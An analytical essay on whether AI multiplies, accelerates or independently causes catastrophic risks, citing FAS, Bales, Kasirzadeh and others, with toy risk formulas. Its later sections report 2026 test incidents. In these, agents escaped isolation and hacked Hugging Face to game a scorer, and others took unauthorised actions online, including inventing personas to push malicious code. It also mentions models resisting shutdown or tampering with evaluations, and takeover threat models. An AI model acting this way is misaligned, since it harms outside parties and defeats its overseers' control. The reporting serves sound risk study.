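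The Federation of American Scientists describes AI as a "capability multiplier". It improves the tools that states, criminals and terrorists already have, but so far it has not given them new kinds of violence. The effect is clearest in cyberattacks, where AI can find flaws, write code to exploit them and adapt when defenders respond, so less skilled attackers can do more. In biology, AI makes the necessary knowledge easier to acquire, but attackers still need laboratory skill and materials. The federation thinks AI is unlikely to help a terrorist group build an advanced nuclear weapon in the near term. A radiological "dirty bomb" is a more realistic worry because AI could help plan one, leaving access to radioactive material as the main obstacle.

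Organisations become more vulnerable as they come to depend on AI. An enemy can corrupt the data used to train a military system or feed false signals to its sensors. Armies also rent computing power from commercial cloud providers, whose data centres and undersea cables are targets. Operators under time pressure tend to accept what the system recommends, and analysts who stop doing a task by hand gradually lose the ability to check the system's work. Some agencies measure success by how many AI systems they have fielded, which gives them a reason to skip tests.

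Among the consequences, the federation is most concerned about officers having less time to decide. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. AI systems that detect threats and draft responses faster leave officers less time to question them. Commanders may feel they must act before the other side does, and nobody can call back a missile strike. If a software error led to the strike, the opponent wouldn't know that and would respond to what it saw.

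A small change in all three terms can matter more than a large change in one. Suppose a company faces a 10 per cent chance of a cyberattack each year, an attack has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and a success costs £1 billion. The expected loss is £20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises each of the three numbers by 30 per cent. The expected loss becomes

0.13 × 0.26 × £1.3 billion ≈ £44 million

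which is about 2.2 times as much, since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2. An analyst who looked only at attackers would have reported a rise of 30 per cent. The 30 per cent is an illustration and comes from no measurement. The same arithmetic also favours the defence, because cutting all three terms by 30 per cent would remove about two-thirds of the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that the formula is a heuristic and shouldn't be taken literally. Its terms aren't independent. If a bank becomes less vulnerable by fixing its software, attackers may move on to a hospital, which raises the threat there. Probabilities also can't exceed 100 per cent, so a country that already suffers cyberattacks every day can't become 30 per cent more likely to suffer one, although the attacks can become more frequent or more damaging.

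### Three views of where AI is going

How much AI might multiply existing dangers depends on how it develops. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps, which differ partly over how capable AI will be and partly over who is acting.

In the "mirage" view, only people act, and AI companies and investors project great significance onto a limited technology, as people did with cryptocurrencies and in earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. The dangers are fraud, wasted capital, and agencies deploying systems that don't work. Even in this view, AI could multiply some existing dangers, mainly because people trust it too much. The view is harder to hold now that AI agents under test have broken into the systems of real organisations, but it remains a useful check on claims about particular products.

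The "normal technology" view compares AI with steam power and electricity. Electricity took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it, and adherents of this view expect AI to spread through institutions at a similar pace. They see the person or organisation using AI as the actor, so the multiplier position fits this view best. Criminals, armies and governments pursue their old aims with a better tool, and the harm comes from misplaced trust, rushed deployment and the spread of capabilities to people who previously lacked the skill.

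The third view, "autonomous power", holds that AI systems may become actors themselves. Its adherents cite the speed of recent progress, the possibility that AI will automate the research that improves AI, and the argument from instrumental convergence, which is central to Carlsmith's report. They compare AI to pandemics and biological evolution. If they are right, AI might still multiply other dangers, but that would no longer be the main worry.

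The federation directs most of its recommendations at the range between the second and third views, where it finds the largest global risks, and does not choose one view over the others. This approach is reasonable for a policy document, but it means that *Converging Risks* doesn't argue purely for the multiplier position.

### When a weakness creates an adversary

The formula works best when threat and vulnerability are separate. A burglar is a threat and an unlocked window is a vulnerability, but the window doesn't create the burglar. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the two are no longer separate if AI systems become autonomous, because a failure of oversight could then create the threat.

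This could happen in training or testing, for the reasons Carlsmith gave. It could also happen in deployment, when a company gives the system passwords, memory and access to other software because it would be of little use without them. A system with the wrong objectives would then be like a disloyal employee who already has keys to the building.

The concession does more damage to the formula than the federation spells out. Risk is zero in the original version if threat is zero, so a world without hostile people would be safe however badly companies supervised their AI. To repair this, one could write threat as the sum of two parts:

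Risk = (T + g(V)) × V × C

T is the threat from people, V is vulnerability and C is consequence. The new term, g(V), is the threat from AI systems that have escaped control, and it grows as oversight weakens. With this term, risk stays above zero even if T is zero. Because vulnerability appears twice, better oversight reduces risk in two ways, by making a rogue system less likely and by leaving it fewer weaknesses to exploit.

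In the formula R = h + m·P + c·J from the first section, h includes the harm from g(V) when no other crisis is in progress. Those who hold the multiplier position can therefore account for loss of control only by accepting part of the case for a separate hazard. The federation does so openly. It says researchers have already induced models to resist shutdown or tamper with their own evaluations in controlled experiments, while critics reply that the experimenters often set up the conditions that encouraged this behaviour.

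### How three institutions use the idea

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept the Doomsday Clock since 1947 as a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 it set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. In the accompanying statement, the Bulletin includes AI among the dangers and warns that it could worsen disinformation, making it harder for the public to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This is close to the collective-behaviour route in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram. But the clock combines all the dangers into a single reading, and the Bulletin doesn't say how much AI contributed to it.

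The 2026 report on catastrophic risks from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, covers AI only in military decision-making. It leaves out AI's role in engineered pathogens, attacks on civilian infrastructure and propaganda, which take up a large part of *Converging Risks*. An advantage of this narrow focus is that a claim about officers, warning systems and minutes of decision time is specific enough to test in a war game.

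The British government distinguishes between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk weakens the economy, society or national security over a longer period. The 2023 National Risk Register classified AI as a chronic risk, and in 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

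Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits the slower forms of multiplication, such as declining trust or the gradual loss of human skill. It also avoids counting the same cyberattack twice, once as a cyberattack and once as an AI risk. The classification is harder to apply to sudden harms. A sudden loss of control, for example, would be an acute event caused by a chronic risk. Officials who plan for a cyberattack or a pandemic also need to know whether AI has made it more likely this year, and a chronic classification doesn't give them a number for that.

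### Is the claim testable?

None of these institutions gives a value for m, and neither do Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen or the Federation of American Scientists. A critic can therefore object that the claim is unfalsifiable, because its proponents can say that AI worsened any war that breaks out and raised the danger even if none does. Climate security arguments had the same weakness, because the term "threat multiplier" became popular long before anyone agreed on how much a degree of warming adds to the risk of war.

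To make the claim testable, someone has to state a baseline and a factor:

m = harm with AI ÷ harm without AI

Measuring how much AI multiplies a harm requires an estimate of the harm without AI, which is difficult because nobody can observe the world without it. For common harms such as fraud, a researcher could compare losses before and after criminals adopted an AI tool, or compare industries where criminals use it heavily with similar industries where they don't. If losses rose equally in both groups of industries, that would cast serious doubt on the multiplier claim. For rarer harms, an experimenter can randomly assign people to attempt a harmless version of the task with or without AI, then compare how far each group gets.

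The Federation of American Scientists recommends that evaluators test AI against specific threats, identify the bottleneck in each, estimate how far AI eases it, and convert the result into an estimate of risk. It also suggests that policymakers ask what evidence would count against any proposal and whether that evidence would arrive in time.

The best reply to the objection is that governments may need to act before anyone can calculate a factor. For nuclear war, there may never be enough cases to do so. The federation notes that there are few, if any, examples of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis, and waiting for more would be dangerous. A government can reasonably act without a number when it understands the mechanism well, for example that an officer with five minutes can check less than one with thirty. But without a number, it can't decide whether reducing the risk from AI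 in warning systems deserves more money than reducing the risk from old missiles or poor communication between rivals. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that AI multiplies every danger, but largely fails against narrower claims that name a danger and a mechanism.

### Could the factor fall below one?

AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find software flaws before attackers do or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Enough such help would bring m below 1. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge these benefits but leave the net effect out of their paper, so they show that AI can raise existential risk in certain ways, but not that it does so overall. They find persuasive reasons to think cybersecurity favours attackers, but note that specialists disagree.

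The three-term formula shows how easily the balance could tip. If AI raises threat by 30 per cent but lowers vulnerability by 30 per cent, and consequence stays the same, risk falls by 9 per cent:

1.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.91

One reply is that the factor can differ from one danger to another. Suppose cybercrime accounts for 60 units of risk and biological weapons for 40. AI might multiply the first by 0.8, because companies patch their software faster, and the second by 1.5, because vaccines take longer to make than pathogens. The total would rise from 100 to 108, so the overall m of 1.08 would suggest almost no effect even though the danger from biological weapons had grown by half.

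Another reply is that attackers can benefit from AI sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, but a hospital has to test a software patch, schedule the downtime and find someone to install it. The factor could be well above 1 for the first year and below 1 by the fifth, and a five-year average would hide the dangerous period. Defensive AI can also introduce weaknesses, since people supervise a system less carefully once it has become reliable.

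The Federation of American Scientists treats how much AI multiplies existing dangers as partly a matter of choice. It proposes that developers give new models to vetted defenders, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing them more widely, and that governments pay for defensive tools and help distribute them. It accepts that this would delay useful work by everyone else, and that officials would have to decide who counts as a defender. The delay would most help organizations that are slow to patch their software, such as local hospitals and water companies, but only if someone also pays for the staff to do the patching.

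## The case for AI as an accelerant of crisis entanglement

People who call AI an accelerant usually mean one of two things. One is that AI's harms will worsen one another. For example, automation puts people out of work, the unemployed become readier to believe AI-written propaganda, and the propaganda makes it harder to pass a law that would have helped them. The other is that AI will tighten the links between crises that would have happened anyway, so that a failed harvest leads to riots sooner or more often.

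Writers use the word "polycrisis" both for AI harms that reinforce one another and for existing crises that AI links more tightly, which makes the two easy to confuse. In the formula R = h + m·P + c·J, harms of the first kind mostly add to h, AI's own hazard, because they need no other crisis to get started. Only tighter links between existing crises raise c. Someone could fully accept that AI harms reinforce one another and still think that c is 1, meaning that AI does not tighten the links between existing crises.

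### Bales's polycrisis threat model

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the first claim in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A threat model describes particular mechanisms by which something could go badly wrong. Bales builds his from three propositions. According to HARMS, AI will do harm in several ways that are worth considering separately. According to INTERACTION, these harms together will be much greater than the sum of their separate effects. According to CATASTROPHE, the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Bales doesn't try to prove any of these. He compares his task to NASA's work of identifying which space mission failures are plausible enough to investigate.

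HARMS is the easiest to accept. Bales covers deliberate misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons), accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them have to occur. New kinds of work might replace the jobs AI takes, for example, though he points out that even a temporary slump could do damage. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he described the hacking skills of language models as rudimentary, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made that description outdated.

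Bales argues for INTERACTION through a general mechanism rather than by going through the harms in pairs. Some harms weaken society's capacity to respond to problems, which makes all the other harms worse. As an invented example, suppose cyberattacks and disinformation would each do 100 units of damage if nobody responded, and that a well-run society prevents 60 per cent of each. The total damage is 40 + 40 = 80 units. If each hampers the response to the other, society might prevent only 30 per cent of each, and the total rises to 70 + 70 = 140. The extra 60 units are what Bales means by interaction.

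He describes four ways society could lose this capacity. First, rising inequality could break the social contract. Drawing on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he argues that when ordinary life gets worse, more people compete for elite positions, and those who fail have a motive to overthrow the elite and a discontented public to help them. Second, society could exhaust itself. Covid-19 took up so much of the British government's and health service's capacity that hospitals had little to spare at the pandemic's peaks. Third, rich people might do nothing, because private hospitals and gated communities would shield them from the worst. Fourth, disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

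The argument about the rich looks the weakest of these. A gated community gives some protection against street violence, but not much against a pathogen or an attack on the banks.

Bales adds that the harms could form loops. Disinformation could disrupt the economy, the resulting unemployment could alienate people, and alienated people might be easier to deceive. The danger then depends on g, the share of the harm that comes back each time round. If the initial harm is H and g is below 1, the total is

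total harm = H ÷ (1 − g)

In a feedback loop between crises, an initial 10 units of harm add up to 20 if each round causes half as much harm as the one before, and to 100 if each causes nine-tenths as much. If each round causes as much harm as the last, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

### From a weakened society to catastrophe

Bales sees three routes from here to existential catastrophe. One, which he calls extreme power concentration, begins when a few people, companies or countries collect most of the benefits of AI. Automated armies and surveillance help them keep their position, while the institutions that might have broken up a monopoly are too weak to act. This route requires some governments to grow stronger, although governments grow weaker in the earlier steps. Bales answers that both could happen, in different countries or one after the other.

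In systemic control loss, companies and governments hand decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to competitors that don't. The systems then pursue their owners' narrow interests, or targets that are easy to measure. A government that let AI maximise GDP, for instance, might get a highly polluting industrial policy that left people no better off. Any company or government that noticed the problem and took back its decisions while others didn't would fall behind.

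The remaining route is the takeover that Carlsmith feared, which Bales argues a polycrisis would make easier. Where power is already concentrated, a single strike can capture much of it. Some historians give this as the reason the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America. A divided and exhausted society would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. Bales presents these points as support for existing arguments about takeover, not as an independent argument.

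Much of CATASTROPHE depends on Ord's definition. Bales thinks most people might live barely tolerable lives in a world run by AI systems, but under that definition even a fairly comfortable world would count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruled out a much better one. Readers who reserve the term for extinction or collapse will accept less of his conclusion, as will those who doubt that any political order lasts long enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

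### How much survives without Bales's assumptions

Bales starts from a world in which no single actor dominates and change is slow enough for people to follow. He also assumes that no AI agent is so insatiable that it would conquer the world to serve a trivial goal. Extreme power concentration contradicts the assumption about dominance, and a takeover seems to need something close to the agents he excludes. He replies that these are starting conditions, not limits on what can happen later. This is a fair reply for power concentration, since the harms he lists help explain how power could pass from many actors to a few. It is less convincing for takeover. Bales explains why a weakened society would be easier to seize and why an AI system would need less ambition to try, but he still needs Carlsmith's argument to explain where that ambition would come from.

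Dropping the assumptions wouldn't make the outlook safer. If one actor already dominated the world, or insatiable agents were already at work, catastrophe could happen more directly, and the polycrisis would explain less of the danger.

His decision to leave out AI's benefits, and any interactions that reduce harm, matters more. He is open about this omission, which he makes because he is studying the scenarios in which things go most wrong. But a dramatic accident could prompt regulation that prevents other harms, AI could make governments more capable, and a polycrisis could even make people warier of a takeover. If these effects are included, INTERACTION could either raise or lower the total damage. If a frightening cyberattack led the government in the earlier example to prevent 75 per cent of both harms, the damage would fall from 80 units to 50.

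The argument still supports only a conditional claim. If AI does more to weaken society's capacity to respond than to strengthen it, its combined harm will probably be greater than the sum of its separate harms. That is enough for Bales's stated aim of showing that the scenario deserves study, but it doesn't show that AI weakens this capacity on balance.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

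In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related argument using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance moves through connected parts. She contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. Her example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that takes over computers, factories and eventually everything else it could use because its only goal is to make paperclips. In the accumulative hypothesis, many lesser disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

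The two hypotheses involve different causes. The paperclip maximiser is a single system that can affect every part of society, and each gain in power makes the next easier. The accumulative hypothesis involves many AI systems, each of which affects only certain sectors and is not an existential threat alone. Their effects reinforce one another where those sectors connect. For instance, governments might use AI to watch their citizens more closely, then respond to resistance with more surveillance until democratic institutions collapse.

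Kasirzadeh compares the final stage to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. As in the Cascade Institute's model of stress and trigger, disruption builds until society reaches a threshold, and then a small disturbance sets off failures in one sector after another.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into blocs centred on the United States and China. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot, and after years of deepfakes they are unwilling to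 believe anyone who tries to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to work together.

The scenario illustrates the hypothesis better than it supports it. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is much more than a modest disturbance and would do enormous harm even to a healthy society, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from the attack and how much from the years of erosion before it. The last stage also depends on war between states, a danger that exists without AI.

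Kasirzadeh also does not give values for the thresholds. She says setting them would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and regular updating. She tells critics who find the whole model too complex to be useful that its complexity helps people decide what to monitor, and she proposes computer simulations to refine it. This reply is only partly convincing, because the people monitoring also need to know which readings indicate danger.

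### Would people correct slow damage in time?

Slow damage gives people time to respond. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. If AI's harms build up over decades, voters, courts and companies will have many chances to change course.

Kasirzadeh answers that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as the harms accumulate, which might happen through Bales's four mechanisms. The ozone agreement required governments to trust the scientists and one another. The same evidence might not lead to action in a society where convincing fakes are widespread, ministries are overwhelmed and rivals are racing ahead.

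A toy model shows what has to be true for this answer to succeed. Let D be the accumulated damage, a the new damage each year, and r the share of D that institutions repair each year:

change in D per year = a − r × D

If r is always 20 per cent and a is 4 units, damage settles at 20 units, because repairs then match the new damage. If a rises to 6, damage settles at 30. Society is worse off, but it doesn't collapse. Now suppose that damage also weakens the institutions that do the repairs:

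r = 0.20 − 0.002 × D

With 4 units of new damage a year, D settles at about 28, which may not look very different from 20. But there is now a threshold at about 72. If a shock pushes damage past it, repairs can't keep up and damage grows without limit. At 6 units a year, damage grows without limit even without a shock, because institutions can never repair more than 5 units a year.

The invented numbers produce both Kasirzadeh's threshold and her trigger. The dispute is therefore about how damage affects r. If AI helps officials detect and fix problems, r could rise. Those who expect it to fall need to say how they would measure it, perhaps by how long a regulator takes to act on a known fault. Without a measure, they could dismiss successful responses as luck while still citing every failure as proof of decay.

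Kasirzadeh cites Covid-19 as evidence of how quickly a local crisis now becomes a global one. The pandemic gives some support to each side. Health systems came under extreme strain and then returned to roughly their previous state. But *Global Systemic Stresses*, a Cascade Institute report (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), points out that staff were more exhausted afterwards and there was more vaccine misinformation, which makes another crisis more likely.

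### How AI could tighten links between other crises

Bales and Kasirzadeh mostly discuss harms that AI causes, though Bales mentions in a note that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. The claim about existing crises needs a separate argument. Suppose that a food shortage leads to unrest, and that the relation between them is simply

unrest = k × shortage

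AI could act as a multiplier by making the shortage worse and so adding to the unrest, for example if data centres compete with farms for water. It is an accelerant if it raises k, so that the same shortage produces more unrest, or if it shortens the delay between shortage and unrest. AI-generated rumours about hoarding, for example, could raise k by spreading before officials can answer them.

The distinction helps in applying the Cascade Institute's six kinds of link to AI. The examples below are hypotheses, not findings.

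| Link between systems | How AI might be involved | Does AI tighten an existing link? |
|---|---|---|
| One stress weighs on two systems | Automation displaces workers while fake content disrupts elections, so the economy and government weaken together | No, it adds a new stress |
| One trigger hits two systems | A fault in one AI service stops hospitals and banks on the same morning | Yes, if they used to rely on separate systems |
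| Stresses worsen each other | Propaganda aimed at people who have lost income turns inequality into political hatred | Yes, if the same inequality now produces more hatred |
| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Two hostile states attack each other's power grids because attack code has become cheap | Yes, if attacks become likelier at the same level of hostility |
| A crisis in one system feeds the stresses or triggers of another | Trading software reacts to a blackout by selling assets before anyone knows its cause | Yes, mainly by shortening the delay |
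| Two crises alter each other's course | Officials who are dealing with a wave of AI-enabled attacks have less time for an epidemic | No, it supplies one of the two crises |

AI could also weaken several of these links. A better harvest forecast might give a government time to import grain before a shortage causes unrest, and software that spots a false rumour early might keep it from spreading.

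Lawrence and colleagues claim less than the table suggests. They include the spread of AI among fourteen stresses on global systems. In their account, it affects six of the nine global systems they consider, beginning in infrastructure and also affecting the economy, energy, food, world order, and social order and governance. Climate heating, changing energy supply and ideological polarisation also affect six, and none of the fourteen affects more. An earlier list from the Cascade Institute had twelve stresses, and its entry on AI was about large language models.

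The authors warn that the count of six measures breadth, not severity. The count also depends on how one sorts the effects. For example, they mention AI-assisted bioterrorism but don't count health among the affected systems, and they mention a possible doubling of data centres' carbon emissions but don't count climate.

Treating AI as a stress puts it mainly in the top row of the table, where it weakens several systems at once. They go further when they write that AI worsens the turmoil of a changing world order and deepens polarisation, both of which are already on their list of stresses. They come closest to calling AI an accelerant when they say it may make the financial system more interconnected and harder to understand, but they add that this depends on how financial firms use it.

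Their general account of what weakens complex systems is more useful for explaining how AI might raise k. One weakness is homogeneity, since thousands of organisations using the same few models may all make the same mistake on the same day. Another is concentration, because trouble at a major hub can disable a whole network. Collins (2026), in *AI and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, warns of dependence on a handful of American-owned cloud providers. A third is having more connections than people can manage, which could easily happen if AI agents acted on one another's messages faster than their owners could read them.

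Lawrence and colleagues also worry about small groups gaining the power to disrupt whole societies. AI may spread that power to criminals and terrorists even as it concentrates wealth in a few companies. A hacker seeking widespread disruption would then have better tools and would need to hit fewer targets, because so many organisations depend on the same suppliers.

### How connected systems fail together

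*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to global catastrophes, which it roughly defines as events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. It keeps the familiar division between hazard and vulnerability but adds amplification, the process by which a disaster grows far beyond its direct effects. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the lost trade cost billions of dollars.

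They class advanced AI as a hazard, but one that people create from within the global system, unlike an asteroid. They also think that economic and social upheaval, or interactions with biological and nuclear dangers, could amplify advances in AI into a catastrophe well before anyone builds an artificial general intelligence. They cite Kasirzadeh on the upheaval, whose work Bales also cites, so the agreement among these authors is not independent confirmation.

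They borrow a thought experiment to explain why connection can be both helpful and dangerous. A hundred ladders lean against a wall. If someone ties them together, each is much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all fall at once. To use invented numbers, suppose each separate ladder has a 5 per cent chance of falling in a storm. About five will fall, and the chance of losing all hundred is practically nil. If tying them together leaves a 1 per cent chance that the whole row falls, the average loss drops from five ladders to one, but the chance of losing every ladder rises to 1 per cent.

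AI could have the same effect on power grids or banks. It might help them share supplies and warnings, which would make small failures rarer, but it could also make it possible for all of them to fail together. The factor c in the formula measures average harm, so it could fall below 1 even if the worst outcome became more likely. Anyone mainly concerned with existential catastrophe would need to assess that outcome separately.

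Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe latent risk, which does no harm until the world enters a particular state. They observe that growing complexity is often hard to reverse, because people lose the equipment and knowledge for older methods. If farmers came to rely on AI to manage irrigation and forgot how to do it themselves, nobody would suffer until a war or solar storm shut down the data centres, when people would most need the food.

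The paper explains why anyone would create such risks in terms of incentives. It is often rational, or seems rational, for governments and companies to do things that endanger everyone. Kyle Kilian develops a similar idea, which he calls structural risk, in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024). He argues that accidents and misuse are not separate from the social and political conditions around them. Conditions such as rivalry between states influence how people build and use AI, and AI in turn changes those conditions, which can create a feedback loop.

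Suppose two hostile states each fear that the other will gain a military advantage from AI. Both deploy new systems before they finish testing them. Each then has more reason to fear a sudden attack or a malfunction on the other side, so each hurries more. Neither state started this loop by misusing AI, and it can continue without any system failing. This is a clearer case of entanglement than most of Bales's examples, because it joins AI to a conflict that began without it. A test ban that both sides could verify could also reverse the loop by giving each less reason to hurry. Kilian proposes studying such loops with simulations and gaming exercises, which would be a first step towards measuring their strength.

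## Whether AI can cause a catastrophe without another crisis

AI deserves its own entry in a list of catastrophic risks if it could cause a catastrophe in an otherwise uneventful year. Evidence for this must show harm that starts with the AI system's own behaviour and would occur with no war, epidemic or breakdown under way. If an army orders an AI system to black out a city, the harm starts with the army. A faulty AI warning system that reports nonexistent missiles does start the harm itself, but it probably kills nobody unless two nuclear powers are already close to war.

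An event can meet both conditions and still be minor. It would show that AI is a catastrophic hazard only if the damage were enormous, or if people could not stop the system before the damage became enormous.

Until recently, the evidence was mainly theoretical arguments such as Carlsmith's and experiments whose critics said the experimenters had invited the behaviour. Then, between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against real people or organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to target those people or organisations.

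### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

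METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were working on test problems that had no solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never put in place, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

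The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The attack ended partly by luck. A large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in the company's own network only on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. The company then stopped the tests and quarantined the model that had done most of the damage. One of its teams had already noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages, but the managers who dealt with a related security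 problem in early July did not grasp the significance.

This case meets both conditions. No person wanted Hugging Face attacked, and no war or epidemic played a part. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent joined it. A few refused, and some of those called the attack unethical.

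However, the damage was comparable to a moderately serious data breach, and nothing suggests that the agents could have kept going once people ended their runs. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, so the investigation isn't evidence either way. OpenAI had also given the agents a hacking task and left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later tested the same tendency and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

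### The British tests and Anthropic's disclosures

AISI tests new models before the public can use them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

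AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents reasoned as if the targets were fictional. It also admits that in several cases the agent failed only because a person was alert.

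After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. In one case the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, before the hosting site automatically removed it. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which was in April.

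Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve. These rates are not comparable because AISI deliberately put every agent online, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have found a way onto the internet.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and a configuration error had made this false. On that account, the harm started with a human mistake, which puts the first condition in doubt. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew much of its July explanation. The models had faced considerable evidence that their targets were real and had tended to explain it away. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs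 that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

This makes the Mythos 5 incident better evidence that AI is a separate hazard than it seemed in July. The error gave the model the opportunity, but a system that respected the limits of its task would have stopped much sooner. Another Claude model did stop when it worked out that its target was real, but it usually continued in reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck.

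For its fuller assessment, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In the four incidents, it saw no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, though METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently.

All of these events happened during hacking tests with some of the usual protections turned off. They show that current systems can take unauthorised, harmful action against outsiders in peacetime. None came close to a catastrophe. People or ordinary security measures stopped some of the activity, but not all of it. One Claude model stopped on its own, and Anthropic discovered the incidents involving Claude only when it later reviewed its records.

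### Does AI give novices a new ability?

The Lancet Commission treats AI help with biological weapons as a way AI could lead to extinction, but this case fits the two conditions less well. An attack could come in peacetime, but it would start with a person who wanted to attack. It counts as a hazard of AI itself only if the attacker could not have succeeded without AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference AI makes in laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

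Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instruction in technique. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks.

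| Outcome | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but chance could easily explain the difference. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a sizeable hindrance to a large help.

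The ratio can be turned into the question that matters here. If AI multiplies the chance of success by *k*, the share of AI users' successes that would not have happened without it is

1 − 1/*k*

With *k* at 1.42, that share is about 30 per cent, so seven in ten of those who succeeded with AI would have succeeded anyway. The share is 62 per cent at the top of the interval, while at the bottom AI prevents more successes than it causes. On the best estimate, AI in mid-2025 was mostly a multiplier for this kind of work. Five people in the internet-only group completed the central tasks, which is direct evidence that AI was not indispensable.

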